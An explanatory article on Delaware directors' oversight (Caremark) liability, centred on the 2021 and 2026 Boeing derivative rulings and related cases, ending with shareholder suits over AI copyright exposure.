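# The 2021 Boeing Derivative Ruling as a Precedent for the Liability of AI Company Directors

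## How shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee risks

The Delaware Court of Chancery's 2021 ruling in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* allowed Boeing shareholders to pursue the company's directors for failing to oversee airplane safety before and between the two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. Lawyers and scholars have cited the ruling to argue that directors of companies that build AI could owe damages if they ignore the dangers of their products. In August 2026 the same judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, dismissed a second safety suit against Boeing's board, over a door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Delaware's courts developed the rules behind both decisions over several decades. Those rules matter far outside the state because many of the largest American companies incorporate there, and Delaware law governs what their directors owe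 them.

### Why the claim belongs to the company

Both Boeing cases were derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf over the company's own losses, and any money they win goes to the company. Passengers' families, or customers who fall ill from a product, have separate claims for their injuries, usually against the company itself. What the company pays them becomes one of the losses that shareholders may try to recover from directors. The Delaware Supreme Court addressed the difference at the start of its opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about contaminated ice cream that killed three people. It called the shareholders' losses less consequential than the deaths but important to the lawsuit. Those losses came from a cash crisis that forced the company to accept an investment on terms that diluted existing shareholders.

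Because the claim belongs to the company, the board normally decides whether to bring it. Delaware's corporation statute puts the board in charge of the company's business, which includes lawsuits. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) describes two ways a shareholder can bring the claim without the board's approval. The shareholder can ask the directors to sue and then show that they wrongfully refused, or can show that asking would have been pointless because the directors could not decide impartially. The second route is called demand futility, and oversight suits usually depend on it. The complaint must allege specific facts, a stricter standard than ordinary civil complaints face, and the shareholder must meet it before getting any discovery.

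### When a board is too compromised to decide

Until late September 2021, Delaware had two tests for demand futility. *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984) governed challenges to a board's decision, and *Rales v. Blasband* (1993) governed complaints that the board had failed to act. The Boeing complaint alleged a failure to act, so the 2021 ruling applied *Rales*. Under that test, the judge asks whether the alleged facts create a reasonable doubt that the board could have used independent and disinterested judgment in answering a demand when the shareholder filed the complaint.

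Directors who would have to vote on suing themselves fail the test only if they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability, which the Delaware Court of Chancery treated as a rare finding in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). Otherwise, a shareholder could get past any board by naming all of its members as defendants. The judge must therefore assess how strong a claim is to settle the procedural question of who controls it, and must do so separately for each claim. *Boeing*, a memorandum by Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas of the law firm Fried Frank, points out that Vice Chancellor Zurn excused demand for the claims against Boeing's directors but dismissed those against its officers, because the shareholders had not explained why the board could not decide whether to sue the officers.

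Loyalty to a defendant can also disqualify a director. Part of *Marchand* concerned claims against two executives of the ice cream maker Blue Bell. The board had 15 votes, five of them held by a single investor's representative. The trial court found reason to doubt the impartiality of directors holding seven votes, one short of the eight the plaintiff needed. The Delaware Supreme Court added an eighth, that of W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief. The chief executive's father had hired Rankin as an assistant in 1981, and the family had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin.

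On September 23, 2021, sixteen days after the Boeing decision, the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) replaced both tests with one. A Facebook shareholder wanted directors to repay what the company had spent in connection with a proposed reclassification of its stock. The court now asks three questions about each director:

- Did the director gain a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
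- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half of the board, the shareholder may sue without asking.

The proportion of directors who must be compromised did not really change. The test in earlier opinions was whether a majority of the board could consider a demand impartially, which is impossible once half of the directors are compromised. *Delaware Supreme Court Announces New Demand Futility Test* (Savitt, McLeod and Reddy, 2021) reports that the trial court in the Facebook case had already used "at least half". Business Law Today's *Delaware Supreme Court Adopts Refined Test for Analyzing Demand Futility* describes the new test as focusing on the directors' position with respect to the demand.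 *Rales* already had that focus, so the new test changed little for oversight suits.

### The two kinds of Caremark claim

For a long time, directors were unlikely to be held liable for poor oversight. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to hold the directors of the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers responsible for antitrust violations by employees. It held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage". The Court of Chancery read that holding narrowly in 1996, in a case about Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken a federal law against paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must judge in good faith whether the company's reporting systems will bring them the information they need. He also called failure of oversight possibly the hardest theory in corporation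 law for a plaintiff to win on.

A *Caremark* claim alleges that directors breached their duty of loyalty by failing in bad faith to oversee the company. Ten years after *Caremark*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard in *Stone*, in wording that judges still quote. In a no-system claim, the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". In a red-flags claim, they had a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", which in practice usually means that they received warnings and knowingly did nothing. For either claim, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

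*Stone* shows that a Caremark plaintiff needs considerably more than a regulator's finding that oversight was inadequate. Two men had run a Ponzi scheme through accounts at AmSouth, an Alabama bank, whose employees failed to file the suspicious activity reports that federal law requires. The bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties, and a Treasury bureau concluded that its anti-money-laundering program "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The shareholders' suit still failed. A consultant's report described a compliance department of nineteen people, a compliance officer who briefed the board every year and a board committee that reviewed the program quarterly, and the shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. The court concluded that the shareholders were treating a bad outcome as proof of bad faith.

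### Why bad faith decides these cases

Directors act in bad faith, in this context, when they knowingly disregard their duties. This is worse than gross negligence, which breaches the duty of care. In *Stone*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that bad-faith failures of oversight breach the duty of loyalty, even when the directors had nothing personally to gain.

The classification can determine whether directors owe damages. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company put a clause in its charter that frees directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Both AmSouth and Citigroup had such a clause. Where one exists, a shareholder who proves only gross negligence recovers no damages from the directors. The directors therefore face no substantial likelihood of liability on that claim, so the board keeps control of it and the suit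 ends before discovery. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Zuckerberg* that claims shielded by such a clause do not excuse demand.

Allen argued that such a demanding test probably benefits shareholders as a class. Qualified people are more willing to serve on boards when an honest mistake cannot ruin them, and the remaining threat of liability still gives them a reason to take the work seriously.

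### Marchand and the mission-critical risk

The facts in *Marchand* come from the complaint and company documents, and at this stage the court had to draw all fair inferences in the plaintiff's favor. From 2009 onward, federal and state inspectors reported problems at Blue Bell's plants, including condensation dripping into ice cream cartons, standing water and open tanks. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew about the positive tests, but the board's minutes from 2014 record no discussion of listeria, though in September the directors heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

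In February 2015 Texas health officials notified Blue Bell of listeria in its samples. The board met on February 19 and did not discuss the listeria. The company began a limited recall on February 23. The directors first discussed the problem on February 25, then left the response to management. In March they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and the staff. Blue Bell recalled all of its products on April 20. Five adults in Kansas and three in Texas had fallen ill, and three of those in Kansas died.

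The trial court dismissed the Caremark claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and managers who reported regularly on operations, so the plaintiff seemed to be challenging how well the controls worked, which is no basis for liability. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed because it found no board-level controls in the record. No committee was responsible for food safety, the board had no schedule for considering it, and no protocol required managers to send safety reports to the board. Blue Bell's compliance with food regulations showed only that management had followed certain rules. General discussions of operations were not enough either, since managers discuss operations at nearly every board meeting of every company.

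The court held that food safety was "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell, which made essentially one product and could survive only if customers trusted it. Directors must at least try to set up a board-level system for monitoring and reporting a risk that central. Once they have tried, the legal standard is easy to meet. The opinion notes that plaintiffs usually lose when they have to concede that a relevant committee, a regular reporting protocol or outside monitors existed. It cites the 2015 dismissal of a suit against the board of General Motors, whose customers were among the people injured and killed. General Motors had a system for reporting risk to its board, and the plaintiffs thought it should have been better. The 2019 ruling gave the plaintiff in the Blue Bell case the right to discovery but did not decide whether the directors were liable.

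Later courts have said that boards must oversee mission-critical operations more rigorously, but the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, in *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, finds that the cases set no clear test for which risks count as mission-critical. The examples collected by Weinstein and colleagues mostly concern health and safety. In one, the directors of Clovis allegedly ignored breaches of the rules for clinical trials of the company's only promising drug.

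### Breaking the law and misjudging the market

Citigroup's shareholders sued over what they said was about $55 billion in exposure to subprime mortgages. They had no body of law to rely on comparable to the food safety law that applied to everything Blue Bell made. The red flags they cited were mostly public signs of a worsening market, such as a 2005 newspaper column about a housing bubble, bankruptcies among mortgage lenders, and downgrades by rating agencies. None pointed to wrongdoing inside the bank. Citigroup also had a board committee for audit and risk, which met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007.

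Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims. He wrote that directors must have systems that would alert them to fraud or crime in the company, but that a duty to catch excessive business risk would be different. A bank earns its returns by taking risks. An enormous loss may result from a poor decision or from a sound decision and bad luck, and a judge who already knows the result is badly placed to tell which. This is why courts apply the business judgment rule, under which they presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Chandler also asked why, if directors must pay for failing to foresee a crash, they should not also pay for failing to profit from it.

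*In re Citigroup* (2009) allows that some set of facts might support a claim that directors failed to oversee business risk. The Delaware law firm Richards, Layton & Finger called the decision both the birth announcement and the obituary of a duty to oversee business performance. *Marchand* lists operational viability and financial performance, alongside legal compliance, among the things directors must monitor, but its holding rests on a safety risk that regulators already policed. It is less clear whether directors must oversee dangers that no binding law addresses. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics reads a 2022 decision dismissing a suit over cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds as leaving open liability for such dangers when the company depends heavily on the activity in question and non-binding industry standards indicate a duty to act.

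### What company documents can prove

Shareholders usually get the particular facts they need to plead about what happened in a boardroom through Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which gives shareholders with a proper purpose a right to inspect company documents. A books-and-records request can yield board minutes, presentations to directors and company policies. The plaintiff in *Marchand* made one before suing, and the minutes supplied much of the case. Boeing handed over more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages. Weinstein and colleagues credit such requests with the recent rise in Caremark claims that survive a motion to dismiss, though they add that each of those cases had egregious facts. Delaware's legislature narrowed this inspection right in 2025.

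Gaps in the documents can hurt a board as much as their contents. A company answering a request has good reason to include papers that help its directors, so if it produces none, a judge may infer that none exist. Vice Chancellor Zurn inferred that Boeing's directors had not discussed airplane safety at meetings where the minutes did not mention it or where there were no minutes. The inference holds only for the motion to dismiss, and directors can rebut it with evidence later. Documents can also defeat the shareholder's claim. In *Stone*, the bank answered the request with an anti-money-laundering policy that its board had adopted four months before anyone at the bank knew of the government's investigation, and the Delaware Supreme Court cited the policy as evidence that the directors had done their job.

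## What the court decided about Boeing's board in 2021

On September 7, 2021, Vice Chancellor Zurn ruled that Boeing shareholders could go ahead with their main claim against the company's directors. Two public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, led the suit. They wanted the directors to repay Boeing some of what the 737 MAX had cost it. Regulators grounded the plane for 20 months after its second crash. In 2020 Boeing put its costs at $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion related to litigation, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022).

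Much of what the funds knew about the boardroom came from internal documents. Two shareholders who asked for records in April 2019 received 81 and 389 documents. A union fund then took its own request to trial and obtained more than 41,000, including internal emails. At this stage of the case, Zurn had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true unless the documents contradicted them. Her 102-page opinion therefore gives the shareholders' version of events, parts of which the directors disputed.

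### Two crashes in less than five months

The placement of the 737 MAX's engines tended to pitch its nose up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could set it off. Boeing had not explained the software well enough to pilots or regulators.

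On October 29, 2018, MCAS drove Lion Air Flight 610 into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and a member of its board, sent the directors a message about the crash on November 5. It did not mention MCAS or the lack of a backup for a faulty sensor. He then invited the directors to an "optional" call on November 23, the day after Thanksgiving. *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification* (Abrams and Shindel, 2021), written by the directors' lawyers, described this call as a special board meeting devoted solely to the accident. It also stated that Muilenburg's briefings covered the view of Boeing's engineers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the plane was still safe to fly.

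The first regular board meeting after the crash came in December. The schedule had five-minute slots for compliance and audit topics, and the directors mainly discussed getting factory production back on track. In February 2019 they considered an internal investigation of the crash but postponed it until the regulators had finished theirs or the board thought one appropriate.

On March 10, 2019, MCAS forced down a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people. On March 13, the board recommended grounding the 737 MAX fleet, and the FAA grounded it the same day.

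### What the board lacked

Zurn treated airplane safety as mission critical for Boeing, as the Delaware Supreme Court had treated food safety for the ice cream maker in *Marchand*. She then looked for the kinds of board-level controls that the ice cream maker had lacked.

No committee of Boeing's board had the job of overseeing airplane safety. The audit committee was responsible for risk but concentrated on financial risk. The court contrasted Boeing with other aviation companies whose boards did have safety committees. Boeing's directors set up a permanent safety committee in August 2019, after both crashes.

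The board also had no regular time for discussing safety, and for long stretches its minutes did not mention it. The shareholders alleged that when the directors did discuss the 737 MAX, they were interested mainly in how fast Boeing could build it and at what cost.

No rule required managers to report to the board on safety. Boeing's internal process for reviewing safety problems ran among managers and had no link to the directors. The board instead received occasional updates from management, which the opinion describes as "one-sided at best and false at worst". This finding answers the defense that the directors heard about safety from Muilenburg, the chief executive, because directors who hear only what he chooses to tell them cannot notice what he leaves out.

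Finally, employees at the 737 MAX factory had complained to managers about safety, compliance, exhausted workers and pressure to keep to the production schedule, but the complaints never reached the board. Directors do not act in bad faith merely because they never received a complaint. These complaints mattered because a board-level reporting system would be expected to pass on information of this kind.

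### Why the regulator's approval was not enough

The directors cited the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX and the extensive safety regulation of Boeing as evidence of oversight. Following *Marchand*, Zurn answered that a company can meet its regulator's minimum requirements even if its board has made no effort to monitor safety. Employees handle compliance with FAA rules, and they can do so without any report reaching a director.

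The FAA's approval was also not fully independent of Boeing. According to the opinion, Boeing had considerable influence over the agency, which often let the company regulate itself. Under one FAA program, Boeing employees did much of the agency's oversight work, so a board that relied on certification was relying partly on Boeing's assessment of its own plane.

### What the directors knew, and when

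As in any Caremark case, the shareholders also had to show that the directors knew they were failing to do their job. Zurn explained at the settlement hearing that under *Marchand*, a judge can infer this from how the company is organized, without first hearing a director testify. The missing committee, discussions and reports therefore counted both as the failure and as evidence that it was deliberate.

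She went further in her 2021 opinion, writing that "no inference is needed" because the board's own words, in an email and press interviews, showed that the directors knew they should have had a system for safety information.

On March 15, 2019, five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins emailed David Calhoun, then lead director, to propose that the board spend an entire two-day meeting reviewing quality at Boeing. Zurn read the email as an admission that the board should already have been doing such work. Calhoun, who later became chief executive, gave interviews in 2019 about the board's response to the crashes. According to the shareholders, he claimed that the board had met within 24 hours of each crash, had assessed the risks of the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash, and had considered whether to recommend grounding it. Zurn called each of these statements knowingly false.

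Three days after the ruling, Abrams and Shindel asked the court to clarify that it had not made findings of fact. They objected that the shareholders had quoted Collins selectively. In the same email he had praised the board's "unwavering commitment to quality and safety" and said he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. They also argued that directors will stop suggesting improvements after an accident if courts treat the suggestions as evidence of bad faith.

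In Calhoun's defense, the lawyers wrote that, according to the interview transcripts, he had said the board met within a day of learning of MCAS's possible role in the second crash, not within a day of the crash itself. They said this statement was true. His statement about the Lion Air crash was harder to defend. He had said that Muilenburg briefed the board "very, very quickly", but the earliest briefing in the record was the message of November 5, a week after the crash. The lawyers replied that the plane had gone down at sea, that Boeing depended on the Indonesian authorities for information, and that discovery might turn up earlier contacts.

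The timing of the evidence is also a problem, because the alleged failures ended on March 10, 2019. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability and insurance, noted that the emails used to show knowledge came after the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Such evidence can still be relevant to the earlier period. Collins had been on the board throughout, so he already knew how it spent its meetings, and his proposal suggests that a full review of quality would be new. It is much less clear that he knew before the second crash that the board's habits fell short of its duty, since he could have learned that from the crash. Calhoun's interviews have the same weakness. If he lied in them, he knew by then what the public expected a responsible board to have done, but that does not establish that he knew it in December 2018.

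The structural inference avoids this difficulty, because the directors knew all along whether they had a safety committee or received safety reports. It is the more secure basis for the ruling, though it requires a judge to infer a state of mind from a gap in the records. Roy Shapira, a law professor at Reichman University, broadly supported the decision. In *Max Oversight Duties*, Shapira (2022) welcomed it as extending the trend toward holding directors accountable for compliance failures. But the full article of the same title (Shapira, 2023) suggested that Zurn may have gone too far in removing the safeguards against hindsight bias, the tendency to see a disaster as more foreseeable once it has happened.

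### The Lion Air crash as a red flag

The shareholders also claimed that the directors had ignored red flags. Unlike the employees' complaints, the Lion Air crash was a warning the directors had certainly received. Zurn found that they accepted Muilenburg's assurances about the plane and did not press for more information.

The red-flags claim fit poorly with the shareholders' main argument, which was that Boeing's board had no reporting system, because under *Stone* a red-flags claim presupposes one. Zurn wrote that she "need not decide" whether the law recognizes the red-flags theory, because the no-system claim was already strong enough. She added that even if the directors' defense was right, they had still ignored the crash and what it revealed about the plane. At the settlement hearing, she said that the shareholders had stated both kinds of claim. The opinion can therefore support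 a red-flags argument, but it does not settle whether shareholders can bring both claims over the same period.

According to Joel Friedlander, the lead lawyer for the pension funds, the court held that the board "was aware or should have been aware" that its response to the Lion Air crash fell short. This wording is somewhat imprecise about knowledge, because only actual awareness would amount to bad faith.

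### What the ruling did not decide

Zurn excused demand because a majority of the board faced a substantial likelihood of liability if the allegations were true. She did not find the directors liable, though some of her sentences sound as if she did. She wrote, for example, that the board "publicly lied" about how it monitored the plane's safety, and Abrams and Shindel complained that readers would take such lines for findings of fact. Five months later, at the settlement hearing in the Delaware Court of Chancery, Zurn gave the reading they had asked for, saying she had not concluded that the directors "were in fact liable or that they had in fact breached their fiduciary duties".

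Zurn also dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers two months before the settlement, as Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* correctly reports. JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' articles, and The Columbian's *Boeing board agrees to $237.5 million settlement of 737 MAX shareholder lawsuit* both describe the settled suit as one against directors and executives, but that was true only of the original complaint. Muilenburg and Calhoun remained defendants because they had served as directors. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* points out that, oddly, many of the directors whom shareholders were suing now had to decide whether Boeing should sue its officers over the same events.

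The shareholders also lost their claim that the board should not have let Muilenburg keep his unvested stock awards when he left. Zurn held that even if the directors wanted him to leave quietly to avoid more public criticism, they could reasonably have thought that a quiet departure protected Boeing's reputation and finances.

The ruling came from a trial court, and the case ended before any trial or appeal. Friedlander told the court that the claim about the years before the Lion Air crash would have been hard to win at trial. The funds would have had to prove that the directors failed in bad faith to set up safety oversight, and that proper oversight would have come soon enough to stop Boeing from building and selling the defective plane. He thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger. But if Boeing had grounded the plane after the first crash, it would still have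 had to pay for the grounding and the repairs. The directors' failure in those months could therefore account only for the additional losses, such as those from the deaths on the Ethiopian Airlines flight and a longer grounding, not for the whole $20 billion.

Friedlander was defending a settlement, so he had reason to stress the risks of trial, but his point about causation is serious. He said that no case law explained how to prove the damages caused by a Caremark violation. Zurn also counted the scarcity of post-trial decisions as a risk for the shareholders. Their own lawyer thought the no-system claim, to which the opinion gives the most weight, would be very difficult to prove.

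### The settlement

The two sides agreed in principle to settle on October 6, 2021, a month after the ruling, and Zurn approved the settlement on February 23, 2022. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Lieff Cabraser, one of the funds' law firms, called it the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in a Delaware court. The funds' lawyers asked for $18.26 million of that money, which would leave Boeing just under $220 million, or about one percent of its estimated losses.

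No director contributed personally to the settlement. The insurance covered up to $550 million, which Friedlander said was more than the defendants most likely to lose at trial could pay. He added that the insurers would not have funded a settlement that also required individuals to pay. One shareholder, Walter Ryan, objected that even a modest personal payment would have sent a message, and his lawyer noted that Muilenburg had left Boeing with $62 million. Zurn called the wish for contrition understandable but said that "the directors have not been held liable". She thought the money and the reforms were worth more to Boeing than an admission of guilt.

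The shareholders had another reason to settle. Even after a judge has excused demand, a board can appoint a special litigation committee of directors to investigate the claims and take control of them. Friedlander had no doubt that Boeing's board would appoint one if the talks failed. The lawsuit would then have stopped for a long time while legal costs used up the insurance, and the committee might have settled for less money and weaker reforms.

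Boeing agreed to several changes in how it oversees safety:

- It would add a director with expertise in aerospace, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three such directors on the board.
- Only independent directors could sit on the board's aerospace safety committee. Its charter would require executives to report specified safety matters to it, including important communications with the FAA and employees' complaints.
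- The chief aerospace safety officer would report to the full board at least twice a year.
- A new ombudsperson would take confidential concerns from the Boeing employees who do oversight work for the FAA.
- Safety would continue to count in setting executives' pay, and the bylaws would require different people to serve as chief executive and board chair.

Boeing had to keep the ombudsperson for five years and the other measures for at least four. Some of the measures made existing practices permanent, since the company already had a safety committee and a chair separate from the CEO. Most of them closely match the gaps in oversight that the 2021 opinion described, and a trial verdict could not have required any of them. The changes also made the next lawsuit harder to bring. When shareholders sued over the door plug that blew out in January 2024, they no longer claimed that Boeing's board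 lacked a reporting system, as Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes.

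## Later court rulings and shareholder suits over AI

On August 13, 2026, Zurn dismissed a second safety suit that pension funds had brought against Boeing's directors and officers, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). She had recently joined the Delaware Supreme Court, as the law firm Skadden notes, and returned to the Court of Chancery to decide the case. In her view, the funds' own complaint described "a board that was attentive to safety".

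### The door-plug blowout

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Investigators found that the plug's four bolts were missing. Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets, and workers at Boeing's factory had to remove the bolts and open the plug to replace the rivets. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without putting the bolts back, inspecting the work or recording the removal.

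The FAA grounded 171 planes and capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. After an audit, it alleged 97 instances of noncompliance at Boeing and Spirit. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement that spared it prosecution over the two crashes, and in 2025 Boeing agreed to pay the victims' families another $444.5 million.

### When a report becomes a red flag

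The funds claimed that the board's reporting system had delivered dozens of warnings and that the directors had ignored them, not that the board lacked such a system. Ninety-five pages of their complaint describe reports and presentations to the board and its committees over three years, on subjects such as inexperienced workers, defective parts from Spirit and debris left inside aircraft. Boeing's lawyers replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is."

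Zurn largely agreed. Drawing on earlier Delaware cases, she required a red flag to meet several conditions:

- The warning must actually have reached the directors.
- It must have shown that the company was breaking the law or heading for a "corporate trauma", the courts' term for a disaster that badly damages the company.
- The need to act must have been so clear that ignoring the warning implies a conscious disregard of duty.
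- The misconduct it pointed to must be similar enough to the later disaster that the board's inaction can be said to have caused it.

Many of the reports failed the second condition because they described business risks. The directors knew, for example, that Boeing had a "[n]ew and inexperienced workforce" after the pandemic. Inexperience contributed directly to the blowout, but hiring inexperienced people is legal, and Zurn treated the updates as signs that the reporting system worked. Other reports concerned rules on stray debris, unapproved parts and the control of tools, but the funds did not allege that problems in these areas had anything to do with the missing bolts.

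The reports on paperwork were stronger evidence. Federal rules required Boeing to record the removal of parts, but its workers had not recorded removing the bolts. The board's annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned FAA investigations and formal actions, but the funds could not show that the directors knew these concerned removal records. That reasoning fits poorly with the 2021 ruling, which faulted directors for accepting the chief executive's assurances without asking for more. A director who reads that the FAA has taken formal action against the company could ask what it was about. Failing to ask may be careless, but under the 2026 ruling it is not bad faith.

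Directors also knew that employees sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly, a practice Boeing called noncompliant stamping. They learned from the 2023 report that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had not yet brought meaningful improvement. This was probably the funds' best evidence, because the board knew about a continuing breach of requirements. Zurn gave more weight to management's response, which included new training, simpler instructions and an analysis of the causes. She concluded that the directors had learned of a risk that managers were addressing and had seen no sign that the board itself had to step in. An unsuccessful effort to fix a problem is therefore poor evidence of directors' bad faith, at least while managers can show the board that they are still trying.

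### Why the production targets did not show bad faith

The funds also argued that the board had approved production schedules Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They relied on a 2011 decision about Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive, according to the complaint, knowingly flouted mine-safety laws to cut costs. Directors who deliberately have a company break the law for profit are disloyal even if the company makes money from it.

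Zurn found nothing like that at Boeing. The funds did not allege that the targets broke any law, so the business judgment rule protected the choice of targets. The documents also showed that management changed its targets. In April 2022 it expected to build 38 of the planes a month by the end of that year, but in December it gave the board a presentation that coded staffing, quality and suppliers as yellow or red risks and moved the date to mid-2023. A board that had kept to its schedule despite such warnings would have been in a weaker position, though the funds would still have had to show that it knew the schedule was unlawful or unsafe.

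The plaintiffs also argued that demand was futile because a federal court in Virginia had refused to dismiss related claims that Boeing's directors misled investors about safety. Zurn held that this did not disqualify the directors from deciding on the oversight claims. She reasoned that what a board tells investors about its oversight is separate from the oversight itself, and that the federal order contained no detailed findings about what the directors knew.

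### The two Boeing records compared

The same judge applied the same requirement of bad faith to two very different sets of facts.

| | Before and between the crashes (2021 ruling) | Before the blowout (2026 ruling) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | None | An independent committee, which met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Time at board meetings | No regular discussion of safety | Safety discussed at every meeting |
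| Reports from managers | Occasional updates, with no rule requiring them | Regular written reports, with significant incidents due within 24 hours or as soon as practicable |
| Problems inside the factory | Employees' complaints never reached the board | The board heard about most of the main manufacturing risks |
| Response to the accident | Four months after the first crash, the board put off an internal investigation | The safety committee met within a day, and a factory inspection followed within two weeks |
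| Main claim | No-system claim | Red-flags claim |
| Result | Claim went ahead, then settled | Claim dismissed |

The Lion Air crash also made the red-flags argument look stronger in 2021 than in the second case, where the funds could not point to a comparable event before the blowout.

The decision does not support the plaintiffs' theory, which Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (May 2026) described as stiffer liability for a company that fails again after reforming. Debevoise & Plimpton read the decision as confirming that recurring safety problems do not lower the standard for bad faith.

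Lawyers differ on how much the ruling changed. The title of a post by Yim, Cohen and other Fried Frank partners, *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, suggests a real shift, while Skadden says the ruling restated long-standing law. Skadden's reading fits the opinion better, because Zurn took each of her conditions from earlier cases. Neither Skadden nor Debevoise & Plimpton mentions an appeal.

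### Officers, hackers and a drug maker

The second Boeing suit also named thirteen officers. Whether officers owe a duty of oversight was unsettled until January 2023, when Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled in a case about McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. Laster held that officers have the same kind of duty as directors, usually limited to the part of the business they run, and that the shareholders had stated a claim against Fairhurst.

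Laster still dismissed the claims against the directors in March 2023, since they had responded to the harassment problem once they knew of it. Because they faced no serious threat of liability, they could decide whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst, so Laster dismissed the claim against him too. The claims against the Boeing officers failed for the same reason in 2026. Zurn did not have to decide whether the officers had done their jobs, because the board faced no serious threat of liability and could decide whether to sue them.

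Her distinction between business and legal risk draws heavily on a 2022 ruling about SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its updates, exposing thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders alleged that the full board had heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years before the attack came to light. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity, so the directors had not utterly failed to set up a system, even if it worked badly. The shareholders also could not identify a law that SolarWinds had broken.

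Glasscock reasoned that without such a law, deciding how much to spend on keeping out criminals is a business judgment. He could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for handling a business risk in bad faith, but wrote that no Delaware court had yet imposed liability on that basis alone. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023. Cybersecurity was central to SolarWinds' business, so the case shows that a complaint needs more than a mission-critical risk to survive a motion to dismiss.

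No-system claims can still succeed at this stage. In litigation over the drug maker Teligent, the no-system claim survived and the red-flags claim failed. The 2026 Boeing ruling does not prevent such claims, because the funds in that case conceded that a system existed.

### What shareholders can obtain before suing

Since 2025, shareholders have had a harder time collecting the evidence these claims need. The amended Section 220 lists the "books and records" they may inspect, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to directors in connection with the board's actions, recent annual financial statements and questionnaires on director independence. The list does not include emails or managers' internal reports. A shareholder must describe the purpose of the request and the documents wanted with reasonable particularity, and the documents must relate specifically to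 that purpose.

A judge can order a company to produce more documents only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those specific documents are essential. If the company has no minutes, the judge can order it to produce their functional equivalent.

Under these rules, the shareholders in the first Boeing case would probably not have obtained over 44,100 documents, or the director's email that Zurn treated as an admission. They could still have used minutes and committee charters to show that nobody on the board was responsible for safety. The amendment therefore weakens no-system claims less than red-flags claims, which may depend on a warning that reached a director by email or in conversation. It also makes formal board papers more valuable to both sides, as Debevoise & Plimpton point out.

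Shareholders cannot easily use documents from other lawsuits to fill gaps in their evidence. The funds in the second Boeing case asked for documents that the company had already produced in related federal litigation. According to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*, Zurn refused and limited them to the records they had obtained through Section 220. The funds had earlier sued for more records under that section but dropped the case, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility*.

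### Suits over AI training data

Shareholders have begun to bring derivative suits over AI, mostly about copyright. *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, August 2026) counted five, against leaders of NVIDIA, Microsoft, Adobe and Apple. They follow a pattern in which authors or artists sue a company for training AI on their work, and a shareholder then sues the directors for exposing the company to those claims. *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit* (The D&O Diary, 2026) notes that directors' liability insurance does not typically cover copyright infringement, but may cover a claim that directors breached their duties by allowing it.

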